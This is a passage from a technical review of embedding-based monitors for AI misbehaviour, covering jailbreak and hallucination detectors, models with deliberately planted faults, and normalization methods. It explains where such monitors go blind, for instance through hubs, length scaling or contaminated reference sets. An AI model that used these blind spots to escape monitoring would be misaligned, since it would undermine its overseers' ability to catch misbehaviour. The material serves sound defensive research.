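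Zhang and colleagues used this observation to build a detector, MTK, which stores 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by distance from the query and records the average rank of the ten closest benign prompts. The average is 5.5 if the ten nearest neighbours are all benign, and at least 55.5 if 50 malicious prompts are closer than any benign one. An isolation forest trained on benign prompts then detects unusual sequences of these averages across the layers.

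Ranks depend only on the order of distances, so distance concentration doesn't compress them. Hubs can still distort the ranks, but averaging over ten benign neighbours limits the effect of any single hub.

Across ten kinds of jailbreak, MTK's average AUROC was between 0.923 and 0.953 on four models. It outperformed seven other detectors in 31 of 40 combinations of model and attack. Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless prompts that contain alarming words, after setting each detector's threshold to flag about 5 per cent of ordinary prompts:

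| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Alarming but harmless prompts flagged | The same, after adding such prompts to the detector's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 95% | 2% | included by default |
| GradCuff | 90% | 12% | 8% |
| SelfDefend | 99% | 55% | 26% |
| HSF | 38% | 32% | 27% |

MTK's advantage comes partly from its reference set. A quarter of its benign examples came from OR-Bench, which also supplied the alarming but harmless test prompts. MTK's 2 per cent false-alarm rate may therefore not hold for other harmless prompts that look suspicious. Adding OR-Bench prompts to the other detectors' training data also reduced their false alarms, but it often made them miss more jailbreaks.

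Another test shows that the drift doesn't erase the signal. MTK worked better with only the deeper half of the layers than with only the shallower half, and best with all of them. It was more sensitive to the choice of reference examples. When Zhang and colleagues built the reference set from one benign and one malicious dataset, AUROC on Llama 2 averaged 0.880, compared with about 0.94 for the default mixture.

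### Errors that similarity does not capture

Some misbehaviour looks normal to embedding-based monitors because it has little to do with similarity of meaning. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested monitors meant to detect hallucinations, defined as statements that a model's source documents don't support. One score was the cosine distance between a response and the closest source document, another used a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and a third compared individual words. The main detector averaged all three.

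Sinha set the threshold from known hallucinations so that the detector would catch about 95 per cent of them. This reverses the conformal rule described earlier, so it limits misses but not false alarms:

| Benchmark | Source of the errors | Hallucinations caught | Faithful responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 96% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 95% | 100% |
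| RAGTruth | Six language models | 95% | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 97% | 50% |

The figure of 50 per cent is very uncertain, because only about 20 of the 238 WikiBio texts were faithful.

Swapped answers are easy to detect because they are usually unrelated to the document, whereas real hallucinations often share its subject and vocabulary. In HaluEval, the average score was 0.332 for hallucinations and 0.302 for faithful responses, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.12. If the scores were normally distributed, AUROC would be only about 0.56.

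A geometric distortion can't be the main cause, because methods that don't compare vectors failed too. The score based on implication flagged every faithful response in HaluEval, as did the cosine score, even when it used a larger encoder from OpenAI. A cross-encoder, which reads the response and the document together instead of embedding them separately, flagged 99 per cent of the faithful responses, and a combination of two implication models flagged 57 per cent.

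When asked to judge the responses directly, GPT-4o-mini caught 67 per cent of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of faithful responses. Sinha estimates that the embedding-based detector, if set to catch the same share of hallucinations, would flag about 78 per cent of faithful responses. The texts therefore contained useful evidence that the similarity scores missed. The most likely explanation is that the embeddings had lost most of this evidence, although Sinha didn't train a classifier on them to check.

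Sinha also argues that hallucinations become harder to detect as models improve, because GPT-3's errors in WikiBio were easier to detect than ChatGPT's in HaluEval. This is weak evidence, since the benchmarks use different tasks and WikiBio has so few faithful texts. Hallucinations had the higher average score in both benchmarks, although Sinha says the direction reversed.

### Results that depend on the benign examples

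A monitor can look accurate because the benign prompts in its test are easy to recognize. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) tested scores based on entropy, which is high when a model's next-token prediction is spread over many tokens. They converted each token's vector at an intermediate layer into such a prediction and tracked how its entropy changed through the prompt. One score, monotonicity, is the share of steps on which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model.

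They compared prompts from three harmful collections with two sets of ordinary benign prompts. They then replaced the ordinary prompts with benign ones from JailbreakBench, which touch on sensitive subjects such as the disposal of medical waste. These are the average AUROCs for monotonicity:

| Model | Ordinary benign prompts | JailbreakBench benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
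| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.759 | 0.436 |

On the JailbreakBench prompts, the score did worse than random guessing, so benign prompts tended to be scored as more harmful than harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether it is harmful.

Hubness and distance concentration can't directly explain this result, because the score doesn't measure distances between prompts. Differences in length or vocabulary are plausible causes, but Nikolenko and colleagues leave comparisons with such simple features to future work. Another of their results also suggests these causes. For Llama, the highest token entropy in the prompt at the first layer had an AUROC of 0.930 with the ordinary benign prompts. The model has hardly begun to combine words at that layer, and a longer prompt has more chances to contain a high-entropy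 token.

The same problem affects *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, in which Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) extracted layer and attention outputs from eight models, compressed them into 20 numbers per prompt, and trained a classifier to recognize jailbreaks. The classifier had high F1 scores for all the models, often from the early layers on. They interpret this as evidence that adversarial intent leaves a stable trace in a model's internal representations.

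The pattern appeared in base models without safety training, in models trained to follow instructions, in a model with its safety training removed, and in Mamba, which has a different architecture. The classifier therefore probably did not rely only on a model's tendency to refuse. The same pattern would be expected if the classifier had learned differences in the prompts themselves.

Kadali and Papalexakis report no controls for prompt length, topic, source or word counts. Length is a particular concern because their method stacks all prompts into one array, so each prompt must have the same number of token positions. Shorter prompts need padding, and the amount of padding could help identify a prompt's class. The separation in early layers is also consistent with a difference in wording, since these layers represent individual words and phrases more than the meaning of the whole prompt.

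The study used 200 prompts from outside the training set, but only to test a defence that skips the layers with the strongest jailbreak signal. The defence stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left 94 of 100 benign prompts unaffected. These results don't establish what the classifier detects, because the new jailbreaks came from the same collection as the training ones, and incoherent replies to jailbreaks counted as successes for the defence. The study also didn't test skipping randomly chosen layers, which might have disrupted the replies as well.

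The choice of benign prompts also affects how well a threshold works. Mishra and colleagues set a linear classifier's threshold using only harmless prompts with alarming words. The classifier then caught far more harmful prompts than the models' refusals did at the same false-alarm rate. But at that threshold it also flagged 59 per cent of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models typically refused 4 per cent of them.

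### Why results vary so widely on "quirky" models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly scores on models in which they had introduced a fault. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name, and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like" name. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, sentiment and other subjects. The detectors' reference data contained only easy questions with Alice-like names, and the test used harder questions with new names of both types.

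They compared Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor on three kinds of features. One was the model's activations. Another estimated how much the model's answer would change if the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, took its average value. The third estimated how much such changes would reduce the accuracy of a separate classifier that predicts the model's answer. The table gives average AUROCs over all the datasets:

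| Features | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Mistral, local outlier factor | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.816 | 0.846 | 0.741 | 0.762 |
| Effects on the answer | 0.827 | 0.850 | 0.639 | 0.730 |
| Effects on the classifier | 0.846 | 0.852 | 0.652 | 0.737 |

The local outlier factor did better in every comparison. With activations, error in estimating the covariance could be part of the reason, because each vector has 4,096 coordinates and the reference sets were small. Estimation error is a weaker explanation for the largest gaps, which came from Llama's effects on the answer and on the classifier. The vectors of effects on the answer have only 32 numbers per layer, one for each attention head. The normal cases may instead form several groups, which a single mean and covariance describe badly.

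Detection performance depended much more on the task than on the choice of score. Across datasets and layers, the AUROCs of the two scores on activations had a correlation of 0.97. Over all the detectors, average AUROC on the arithmetic datasets was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On the other datasets, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.91 for Mistral and from 0.42 to 0.53 for Llama.

Much of this variation is correlated with how far apart the Alice and Bob activations are. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the two group means by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. In the earlier example with 768 coordinates, the distance score mostly missed a shift of 5 in one coordinate, where the ratio is about 0.03, but caught a shift of 0.5 in every coordinate, where the ratio is about 0.24. Weak separation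 relative to the overall spread therefore plausibly explains some of the failures.

Other failures have nothing to do with geometry. On several datasets, Llama never learned to treat Alice and Bob prompts differently, so there was no misbehaviour to detect. The paper describes excluding such cases, but its breakdown by dataset still lists some. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors generally did worse when switching the name had little effect on the model's answers. The sentiment dataset was an exception, because detectors performed poorly there even though switching the name changed the models' behaviour.

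The science questions also differed in their correct answers, which were "true" for more than 99 per cent of the easy reference examples and "false" for more than 99 per cent of the hard test examples. This shift affected the Alice and Bob test questions alike, so it could easily hide the difference between them.

Some high scores probably came from the names rather than the behaviour. The original task used only the names Alice and Bob, and adding more names lowered AUROC on most datasets, often by a lot. Even with the extra names, detectors averaged 0.878 on modular addition with Mistral, although Mistral had not learned the faulty behaviour there. Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations also did slightly better on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.828) than on questions where they would disagree (0.790). It may have detected the faulty reasoning behind a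 correct answer, or only responded to the type of name.

A method that also uses unlabelled test data gives the clearest evidence that the weighting of directions matters. It whitens the test activations with the covariance of the reference set, then gives extra weight to the direction in which the whitened activations vary most. Compared with ordinary Mahalanobis distance, this raised AUROC from 0.816 to 0.936 on Mistral and from 0.741 to 0.791 on Llama. The activations therefore contained a signal that ordinary Mahalanobis distance diluted. But the method needs a set of new cases that already includes the misbehaviour, so it can't detect the first case as it happens.

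## Normalizations and what they fix

Simple transformations can correct a large shared mean, dominant directions or hubs. Researchers developed many of these transformations for retrieval, in which a system ranks stored items for one query. A monitor ranks queries against one another, so a correction that improves retrieval may not help a monitor or may even destroy its signal.

Suppose query A has cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to two reference vectors, and query B has 0.3 and 0.2. A retrieval system picks the first reference for both queries. If it subtracts each query's average similarity, the scores become 0.05 and −0.05 for both, and it still picks the first reference. But a monitor that uses the new scores will treat A and B the same, even though B is much farther from the reference set. Adding a term that depends only on the query shifts all of that query's scores equally, so it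 can completely change how queries rank by anomaly without affecting how references rank for each query.

In *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that the query's term in their method doesn't affect rankings. Salvy and colleagues add that finding a query's nearest neighbours doesn't require the query's correction factor, but measuring its distance to them does.

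### Centring and scaling to unit length

Centring subtracts the mean of the reference set from every vector. Scaling divides each vector by its length:

$$x' = x - \mu, \qquad \hat{x} = \frac{x'}{\lVert x' \rVert}.$$

Centring removes a large shared mean that would otherwise make all cosines high. It leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. The mean has to come from the reference set, because centring a group of misbehaving cases on its own mean would remove any shift the whole group shares.

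Scaling removes differences in length, which give central vectors their advantage as neighbours. In the earlier example with ten clusters of ordinary sessions, one generic log near the overall mean was the nearest neighbour of almost everything, so the monitor missed a misbehaving session. After centring and scaling, the log is no closer to a session than any unrelated vector. A normal session is then about 1.05 from its nearest neighbour and the misbehaving one about 1.31, so the monitor can tell them apart again.

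Centring should come before scaling. When the mean is much longer than the centred parts, the full vectors already have nearly equal lengths, so scaling them first changes little and central vectors keep their advantage. But scaling after centring magnifies noise in queries close to the mean. If a very generic text has a centred part a tenth of the usual length, scaling enlarges it ten times as much as a typical one, even though its direction may mean very little.

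The best-known evidence that scaling vectors to length one helps anomaly detection comes from images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) scored each image by the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the training data. Normal images had longer vectors than outliers, so they were far from one another, and the outliers looked closer to the training data. With ImageNet as the normal data and a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of normal images, scaling reduced the share of outliers missed from about 99 per cent to 38 per cent.

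Length therefore carried a strong signal in these embeddings, but the unscaled distance score used it with the wrong sign. Scaling fixed this by discarding length. In other cases, length may be the only evidence of misbehaviour. In the example with 768 independent standard normal coordinates, a distance monitor caught about 98 per cent of cases of one kind of misbehaviour, which shifted every coordinate by 0.5. After scaling, the monitor would catch only about 1 per cent, the same as its false-alarm rate, because the reference directions cover the sphere evenly and no direction is unusual.

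Scaling also reduces false alarms in that example. A harmless format change that raised every coordinate's variance by 10 per cent pushed the false-alarm rate to about 34 per cent, and scaling would bring it back to 1 per cent. The harmful and harmless changes both appear only as extra length, so scaling removes both. A monitor can keep the information by scoring length separately, with thresholds for unusually long and unusually short vectors.

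### Standardizing coordinates and removing directions

Standardization gives every coordinate mean zero and variance one across the reference set:

$$x'_j = \frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

Standardization corrects rogue dimensions. When the coordinates are independent, it is the same as whitening. So in the example where one coordinate had variance 100 and the other 767 had variance 0.1, a monitor using either method detects broad shifts in the 767 coordinates but misses most shifts in the dominant one.

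Standardization is much easier to estimate than whitening. With 1,000 normally distributed reference vectors, each estimated standard deviation has an error of only about 2 per cent, however many coordinates there are. But standardization can't correct a dominant direction that is spread over many coordinates. If the direction with variance 100 made equal angles with all 768 axes, every coordinate would have a variance of about 0.23. Standardization would multiply every vector by the same number, leaving the direction equally dominant. Standardization can also magnify harmless changes in a coordinate that hardly varies in the reference set.

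A stronger version, f-norm, changes the shape of each coordinate's distribution (Nielsen and Hansen, 2023, *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*). For each coordinate, it draws as many standard normal numbers as there are vectors and replaces each value with the random number of the same rank. It then scales each vector to length one. The replacement keeps the order of the values in each coordinate but discards the gaps between them. With 10,000 vectors, the largest replacement value is typically about 3.9, whether the original value was 5 or 50 standard deviations above the mean.

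Nielsen and Hansen applied f-norm to the training and test vectors together, so each normalized test vector depends on the rest of the test set. A monitor that scores sessions as they arrive would need a fixed mapping based on the reference set.

Removing leading components deals with dominant directions whatever their angle to the axes. If $v_1, \dots, v_m$ are the $m$ directions of highest variance in the reference set, each vector becomes

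$$x'' = (x - \mu) - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(v_i \cdot (x - \mu)\right) v_i.$$

In Parupudi's tests on sentence similarity, paraphrase and inference, removing the ten leading directions improved cosine similarity only on encoders with a dominant coordinate. Removing just the first direction gave a little under half of that gain. Removing all ten shrank the advantage of the best alternative to cosine by 87 per cent, while removing ten random directions as a control shrank it by only 10 per cent. This is good evidence that the leading directions cause the problem, although removing them also deletes any other information they hold.

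Removing a direction hides any misbehaviour that lies entirely in it, whereas whitening leaves a weak signal there. Scoring the removed part separately is safer. In the example with one dominant coordinate, a monitor could use one threshold for that coordinate and another for the remaining 767, each set to flag 0.5 per cent of normal cases, for a total false-alarm rate of at most 1 per cent. It would catch about 99 per cent of the shifts in the dominant coordinate and about 96 per cent of the broad shifts in the others, while a single score detects only one of the two kinds of shift well.

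### Local scaling and CSLS

Other corrections leave the vectors alone and change the distances. Local scaling measures a distance relative to what is usual around its two endpoints. Let $\mu_K(x)$ be the average distance from $x$ to its $K$ nearest reference vectors. One common form, called NICDM, is

$$d'(q, x) = \frac{d(q, x)}{\sqrt{\mu_K(q)\,\mu_K(x)}}.$$

This normalization corrects for differences in density, such as those between tightly packed templated requests and open-ended conversations. If $K = 1$ and $x$ is the query's nearest neighbour, then $\mu_1(q) = d(q, x)$ and the score becomes $\sqrt{d(q,x)/\mu_1(x)}$, which ranks queries in the same order as the distance ratio in the music experiments.

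Retrieval software can omit $\mu_K(q)$ to save time, but doing so can reverse an anomaly ranking. Suppose one query is at distance 2 from its nearest neighbour in a region where such distances are usually 1, and another is at distance 6 in a region where 6 is normal. The full formula gives scores of 1.41 and 1.00, so the first is more anomalous. Without $\mu_K(q)$, the scores are 2.00 and 2.45, and the second looks more anomalous.

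Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), a method for matching words between languages, applies the same idea to cosines. Let $r(q)$ be the average cosine between $q$ and its $K$ nearest reference vectors, and let $r(x)$ be the same average for a reference vector $x$. Then

$$\text{CSLS}(q, x) = 2\cos(q, x) - r(q) - r(x).$$

In translation, $r(x)$ comes from vectors in the other language. A monitor can compute it from the other reference vectors. If $K = 1$ and $x$ is the query's nearest neighbour, then $\cos(q, x) = r(q)$, and

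$$\text{CSLS}(q, x) = r(q) - r(x).$$

The score is therefore the difference between the query's local similarity and its neighbour's. For larger $K$, averaging over the query's $K$ nearest neighbours gives a similar result:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x \in N_K(q)} \text{CSLS}(q, x) = r(q) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{x \in N_K(q)} r(x).$$

CSLS is very close to the local outlier factor, which compares densities by a ratio instead of similarities by a difference, so it has some of the same weaknesses. If a hub is the nearest neighbour of both a normal and a misbehaving query, the score with $K=1$ subtracts the same $r(x)$ from both, which can't help to separate them.

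A few misbehaving cases in the reference set can also do more harm under local scaling. A stray misbehaving example is far from every other reference vector, so its $\mu_K(x)$ is large, which makes the corrected distance between it and a new case of the same misbehaviour small.

Whether local scaling helps depends on the data. Sun and colleagues compared plain nearest-neighbour distance on scaled vectors with the local outlier factor, using CIFAR-10, small images of ten kinds of object, as the normal data. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, nearest-neighbour distance missed 11 per cent of outliers, while the local outlier factor missed 40 per cent on embeddings from the same type of training. If normal cases have similar density everywhere, a local correction has little to fix and adds noise from the estimates of $\mu_K$ or $r$.

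### Mutual proximity

Mutual proximity, the correction from the music experiments, estimates how likely two points are to be each other's nearest neighbour. A common version treats the two directions as independent:

$$\text{MP}(q, x) = P\left(D_q > d(q,x)\right) \cdot P\left(D_x > d(q,x)\right).$$

$D_q$ is the distance from $q$ to a random reference vector, and $D_x$ is the distance from $x$ to one. A value near 1 means that $q$ and $x$ are close to each other compared with how far each usually is from a reference vector.

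For the query's nearest neighbour, the first factor is always close to 1, however remote the query is, because almost every other reference vector is farther from the query. The signal comes from the second factor, which measures how far down that neighbour's own list of neighbours the query would appear. Mutual proximity is therefore related to reverse-neighbour scores such as CFOF.

The second factor can cancel a hub's effect. In the example with ten clusters, the generic log is about 25 from every ordinary session, so a query at distance 25 is no closer to the log than an average session is, and their mutual proximity is about 0.5. A normal query has a mutual proximity above 0.99 with its closest ordinary session, while the misbehaving query's highest value is about 0.9. The hub no longer hides the misbehaving query, even though the correction uses the original vectors.

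Mutual proximity corrects for hubs in the reference set, but a query at the overall mean still looks normal, even though the centre is empty. The query is closer to each ordinary session than almost any other session is, so the second factor is close to 1 for all of them. The first factor is also close to 1 for the query's closest sessions, so its best mutual proximity is as high as a normal query's.

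Nielsen and Hansen tested mutual proximity and f-norm on nearest-neighbour text classification. They used 540 versions of Sentence-BERT, a family of sentence encoders, that they trained themselves, and four existing encoders trained on more data. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, combining the two methods reduced the existing encoders' k-occurrence skewness to about 2, from between 6.6 and 11.5. Their classification error rates fell by 7 to 9 per cent in relative terms, in one case from 0.318 to 0.289.

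On two other collections, where skewness was already around 2, the same encoders improved little or not at all. Among the versions Nielsen and Hansen trained themselves, the combination always reduced errors when the original skewness was above 3. They suggest that when hubness is low, the transformation harms the learned structure more than it helps.

Mutual proximity alone increased skewness on 20 Newsgroups because it left ten very large hubs in place, all of them empty or blank texts. The dataset contained 268 such texts, of which 252 appeared in no neighbour list and 10 appeared in more than 100. The blank texts probably had identical or nearly identical vectors. Each one needs ten neighbours, and if software breaks ties the same way each time, the same ten texts fill all their lists. Adding f-norm removed these hubs, perhaps because it replaces equal values with slightly different ones.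 A monitor's builders can fix the same problem more simply by removing duplicates and empty logs from the reference set.

### Inverted softmax and Sinkhorn normalization

Inverted softmax penalizes reference vectors that resemble many queries. Take a bank of queries $q_1, \dots, q_m$ and let $S(q, x)$ be cosine similarity. The corrected similarity is

$$S'(q, x) = S(q, x) - \tau \log \sum_{i=1}^{m} \exp\left(\frac{S(q_i, x)}{\tau}\right).$$

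The second term is large when $x$ is close to many queries in the bank, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how much the closest ones dominate. When $\tau$ is very small, the term is almost exactly the highest similarity between $x$ and any query in the bank. If $x$ is the query's nearest neighbour, the score then becomes the CSLS difference for $K=1$, with $r(x)$ measured on the bank.

The penalty depends only on $x$ and the bank. If the bank is a fixed set of normal queries, a monitor can use $S'$ without losing information about how far a new query is from everything. But in many retrieval experiments the bank is the test set, so each score depends on the other test queries.

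Sinkhorn normalization goes further by correcting both sides. It converts similarities into a table of probabilities,

$$\pi_{ij} = \exp\left(\frac{S(q_i, x_j) + a_i + b_j}{\tau}\right),$$

and repeatedly adjusts the query terms $a_i$ and the reference terms $b_j$ until every row has the same total and every column has the same total. Equal column totals stop a few references from dominating. Equal row totals mean that every query has the same total affinity to the reference set, whether it is close to many references or remote from all of them. The queries A and B from the opening example would have identical rows. A monitor should therefore use $S(q, x_j) + b_j$ and discard $a_i$.

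Pan and colleagues tested both methods on retrieval across media, including finding the photograph or video that matches a caption. The table gives the percentage of captions for which the correct item ranked first:

| Dataset and query bank | No correction | Inverted softmax | Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k photographs, test captions | 58.8 | 66.8 | 69.3 |
| Flickr30k photographs, training captions | 58.8 | 65.1 | 66.3 |
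| MSR-VTT videos, test captions | 43.9 | 46.4 | 49.2 |
| MSR-VTT videos, training captions | 43.9 | 44.8 | 44.5 |

The gains were largest when the methods used all the test captions, which a live monitor can't do. With training captions instead, the gain on videos almost disappeared. Pan and colleagues attribute this to differences between the training and test captions, and found that retrieval was much worse when the query bank came from another dataset. They recovered part of the loss by adding a second bank of training items, which raised the results with training captions to 67.1 on photographs and 45.2 on videos.

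On Flickr30k, with the test captions as the bank, inverted softmax reduced the skewness of k-occurrence from 2.24 to 0.50, and Sinkhorn normalization reduced it to 0.07. Skewness only measures how evenly queries share their neighbours, so even a value near zero would not show that a monitor can separate misbehaviour from normal work.

### A correction that can erase the anomaly

GICDM, a method from Salvy and colleagues, evaluates generative models by checking whether each generated image lies close enough to real ones. This task is closer to anomaly detection than retrieval is. The researchers had to correct new points without letting those points affect one another, and a monitor must do the same.

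GICDM starts with ICDM, which applies local scaling repeatedly to the real data until the average distance to $K$ neighbours is the same for every point. Each real point $x$ gets a factor $\delta_x$, and the corrected distance between two real points is their original distance multiplied by both factors. This expands the space around points in dense regions and contracts it around isolated ones. Of the methods Salvy and colleagues compared, ICDM reduced hubness the most on all 17 combinations of dataset and encoder.

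A generated point $q$ also needs a factor. Salvy and colleagues first assume that it comes from the same distribution as the real data, so its average corrected distance to its neighbours should equal the real average $\bar{\mu}$. If $N$ is the set of its $K+1$ nearest real points after correction, this gives

$$\delta_q = \frac{\bar{\mu}}{\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{x \in N} \delta_x\, d(q, x)}.$$

But then the average corrected distance is

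$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{x \in N} \delta_q\, \delta_x\, d(q, x) = \bar{\mu}$$

for every query. A monitor that used this average as its anomaly score would give a normal session and a completely unrelated one the same score.

Salvy and colleagues recognize this problem and add a filter. It compares $\delta_q$ with the average factor $\bar{\delta}$ of the query's neighbours and rejects the query if

$$\frac{\lvert \bar{\delta} - \delta_q \rvert}{\bar{\delta}}$$

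exceeds the 95th percentile of the same quantity for real points. The filter is itself an anomaly detector, and it can reject a query for being unusually close to its neighbours as well as unusually far. This could catch a query at the empty centre. In the 768-coordinate example, the ratio of such a query's tenth-neighbour distance to that of its neighbours is roughly 0.73, compared with 1.02 for a typical normal query. The local outlier factor hides this difference.

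The filter can still fail if the query's distance to its neighbours matches their distances to one another. With 10,000 standard normal reference vectors, a query at the centre would wrongly pass at roughly 40 dimensions if the filter used the 10th neighbour, and at roughly 23 if it used the 100th. Salvy and colleagues therefore apply the filter with two values of $K$, one ten times the other, and reject a point if it fails either test. In a simulation where real and generated points never overlap, the method needed all three of its parts to give the correct score of zero at every dimension tested.

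On a benchmark of 30 synthetic tests, GICDM raised the number passed by the best measure of realism from 18 to 23, and by the best measure of variety from 18 to 22. Salvy and colleagues also compared realism scores with how often people mistook generated images for real ones. With DINOv3 embeddings, GICDM raised the correlation from 0.82 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10, from 0.67 to 0.82 on ImageNet and from 0.94 to 0.97 on pictures of bedrooms. These results concern whole collections of generated images, so they don't show how well GICDM would rank individual anomalies. The method helps only when the underlying measure tolerates outliers in the real data.

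### Rank-based and absolute-difference metrics

Cosine similarity multiplies coordinates and Euclidean distance squares their differences, so one large coordinate can outweigh hundreds of small ones. A rank-based metric replaces each coordinate with its rank within its own vector, then correlates the two sets of ranks. The largest coordinate counts only as the highest rank, however large it is. Manhattan distance adds absolute differences instead of squared ones, and Canberra distance also divides each difference by the size of the two coordinates.

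Parupudi found that these metrics help only when an encoder has a dominant coordinate to suppress. On the nine encoders that had one, the average gain in rank correlation over cosine was 0.053 for the rank-based metric, 0.051 for Canberra distance and 0.028 for Manhattan distance. Scaling the vectors to unit length hardly changed these gains, so they did not come from using the vectors' length.

The geometry of a model's embeddings was a more reliable guide than its type of training to whether other metrics would improve on cosine similarity. E5-Mistral was trained for cosine similarity but still has a dominant coordinate, and other metrics improved its results. Multilingual BERT was not trained that way, but its variance is well spread, and other metrics did not improve its results. Parupudi's experiments test how well the metrics judge whether two sentences have related meanings, not how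 well they detect anomalies.

Converting coordinates to ranks can remove a signal completely. In the 768-coordinate example, suppose misbehaviour adds 0.5 to every coordinate. Their order stays the same, so a rank-based metric misses every case, although the original distance score detects about 98 per cent. A large shift in one coordinate also has a limited effect, because it moves that coordinate by at most 767 ranks and each of the others by at most one.

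### Tests on anomaly detection

*Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation* (Fihey, Labeau and Mozharovskyi, 2026) is the most directly relevant study for text. Most of its experiments used classification tasks from MTEB, a standard benchmark for text encoders, converted into anomaly detection tasks. The geometry of encoders trained to capture similarity appeared to suit standard detectors better. A simple post-processing step that fitted the embeddings to the detectors' assumptions also improved detection significantly. The result supports correcting anisotropy before scoring text, but anomalies taken from classification tasks probably differ from normal texts in topic or category. Misbehaviour during ordinary work may differ much less from normal text.

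Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, tested whether whitening helps to recognize unfamiliar program code. Their data consisted of 8,065 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a vulnerable version and its repaired version. They held back three kinds of unfamiliar code: new repair patterns, whole software projects and vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024. The embeddings came from CodeBERT, a small encoder for code. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three kinds of unfamiliar code:

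| Score | Best setting | Average over all settings |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours by cosine, whitened | 0.739 | 0.613 |
| Nearest neighbours by cosine, original vectors | 0.710 | 0.576 |
| Mahalanobis distance with separate coordinates | 0.547 | 0.513 |

Whitening improved the best result by about 0.03 and the average by about 0.04. The best results are somewhat inflated because they were selected from a search over layers, model versions and numbers of neighbours. Scaling the whitened vectors to length one changed nothing because cosine similarity already ignores length.

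The Mahalanobis score in this comparison divides each coordinate by its own spread and ignores correlations, so it effectively standardizes the vectors and then measures distance to a class mean. Ievtushenko and colleagues attribute its poor result to the many separate groups in the code, which a class mean describes badly. With whitened vectors, the best AUROC fell from 0.739 with one neighbour to 0.598 with 100, which fits that explanation. The poor Mahalanobis result therefore does not show that standardization failed.

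These scores detect whether code is unfamiliar, not whether it is vulnerable. A fine-tuned CodeBERT separated vulnerable functions from repaired ones with an accuracy of 0.834 on the tenth of test cases closest to the training data, but only 0.479 on the farthest tenth. Even so, distance from the training data predicted individual errors only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.593. A monitor's builders could similarly treat unfamiliarity as a sign that its other judgments are less reliable, but not as evidence of misbehaviour.

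*FORTE* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) uses four statistics instead of a single corrected distance. Its detector, Forte, embeds each image with three encoders and computes the four statistics once per encoder. The first two use the distance from each reference vector to its own $k$-th neighbour. The first is whether the new image lies within that distance of any reference vector. The second is the number of reference vectors for which it does, which is the reverse-neighbour count described earlier, up to a constant factor. The other two use the distance from the new image to its $k$-th neighbour among the test images. The third is the share of reference vectors within that distance, and the fourth is whether there are any.

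Forte then models how these statistics are distributed for normal images and flags images with unusual combinations. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, one version had an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.569 for the best earlier label-free method tested. That method used models trained only on the normal images, while Forte used large pretrained encoders, so the gain doesn't come from the statistics alone.

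The two statistics based on other test images work well when outliers arrive together. Similar outliers are close to one another, so their neighbourhoods are small and contain few or no reference vectors. But the statistics carry almost no signal when a single outlier arrives among normal images and there are as many test images as reference vectors. The outlier's $k$-th nearest test image is then a normal one, and about $k$ reference vectors lie within the same distance, just as for a normal query. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that these statistics make Forte a comparison of two samples, but think this is usually not a problem in production. It could be a serious weakness in a monitor for rare misbehaviour.

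### Choosing a correction

The right correction depends on which distortion is present, so a monitor's builders should measure the geometry before changing it. *scikit-hubness* (Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer, 2019) provides software that measures hubness and applies mutual proximity, local scaling and related methods. For exact versions of these methods, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size, and the software includes faster approximations.

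Builders should estimate every mean, spread, direction and local scale from the reference set or a fixed bank of normal cases. They then need to apply the same correction to held-out normal cases and set a new threshold from those scores. No normalization can restore information that the encoder has discarded.

| Pathology | Symptom | Correction | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance concentration | Scores fall in a narrow band | Set thresholds from held-out normal cases; remove directions known to be irrelevant | A new threshold does not improve the ranking, and a discarded direction may carry the signal |
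| Large shared mean | Random pairs have high cosine similarity | Centre on the reference mean | Later scaling magnifies noise in queries near the mean |
| Misleading vector lengths | Scores mostly follow length | Scale to unit length | Deletes misbehaviour that appears only in length |
| Dominant coordinate | One coordinate holds much of the variance | Standardize, or use a rank-based metric | Standardization magnifies changes in nearly constant coordinates; ranks miss uniform shifts |
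| Dominant direction across many coordinates | A few principal components hold most of the variance | Whiten, or remove the leading components | Weakens or deletes misbehaviour in those directions |
| Uneven local density | Loosely packed kinds of work cause most false alarms | Local scaling, CSLS or the local outlier factor | Misbehaviour in the reference set makes similar new cases look normal |
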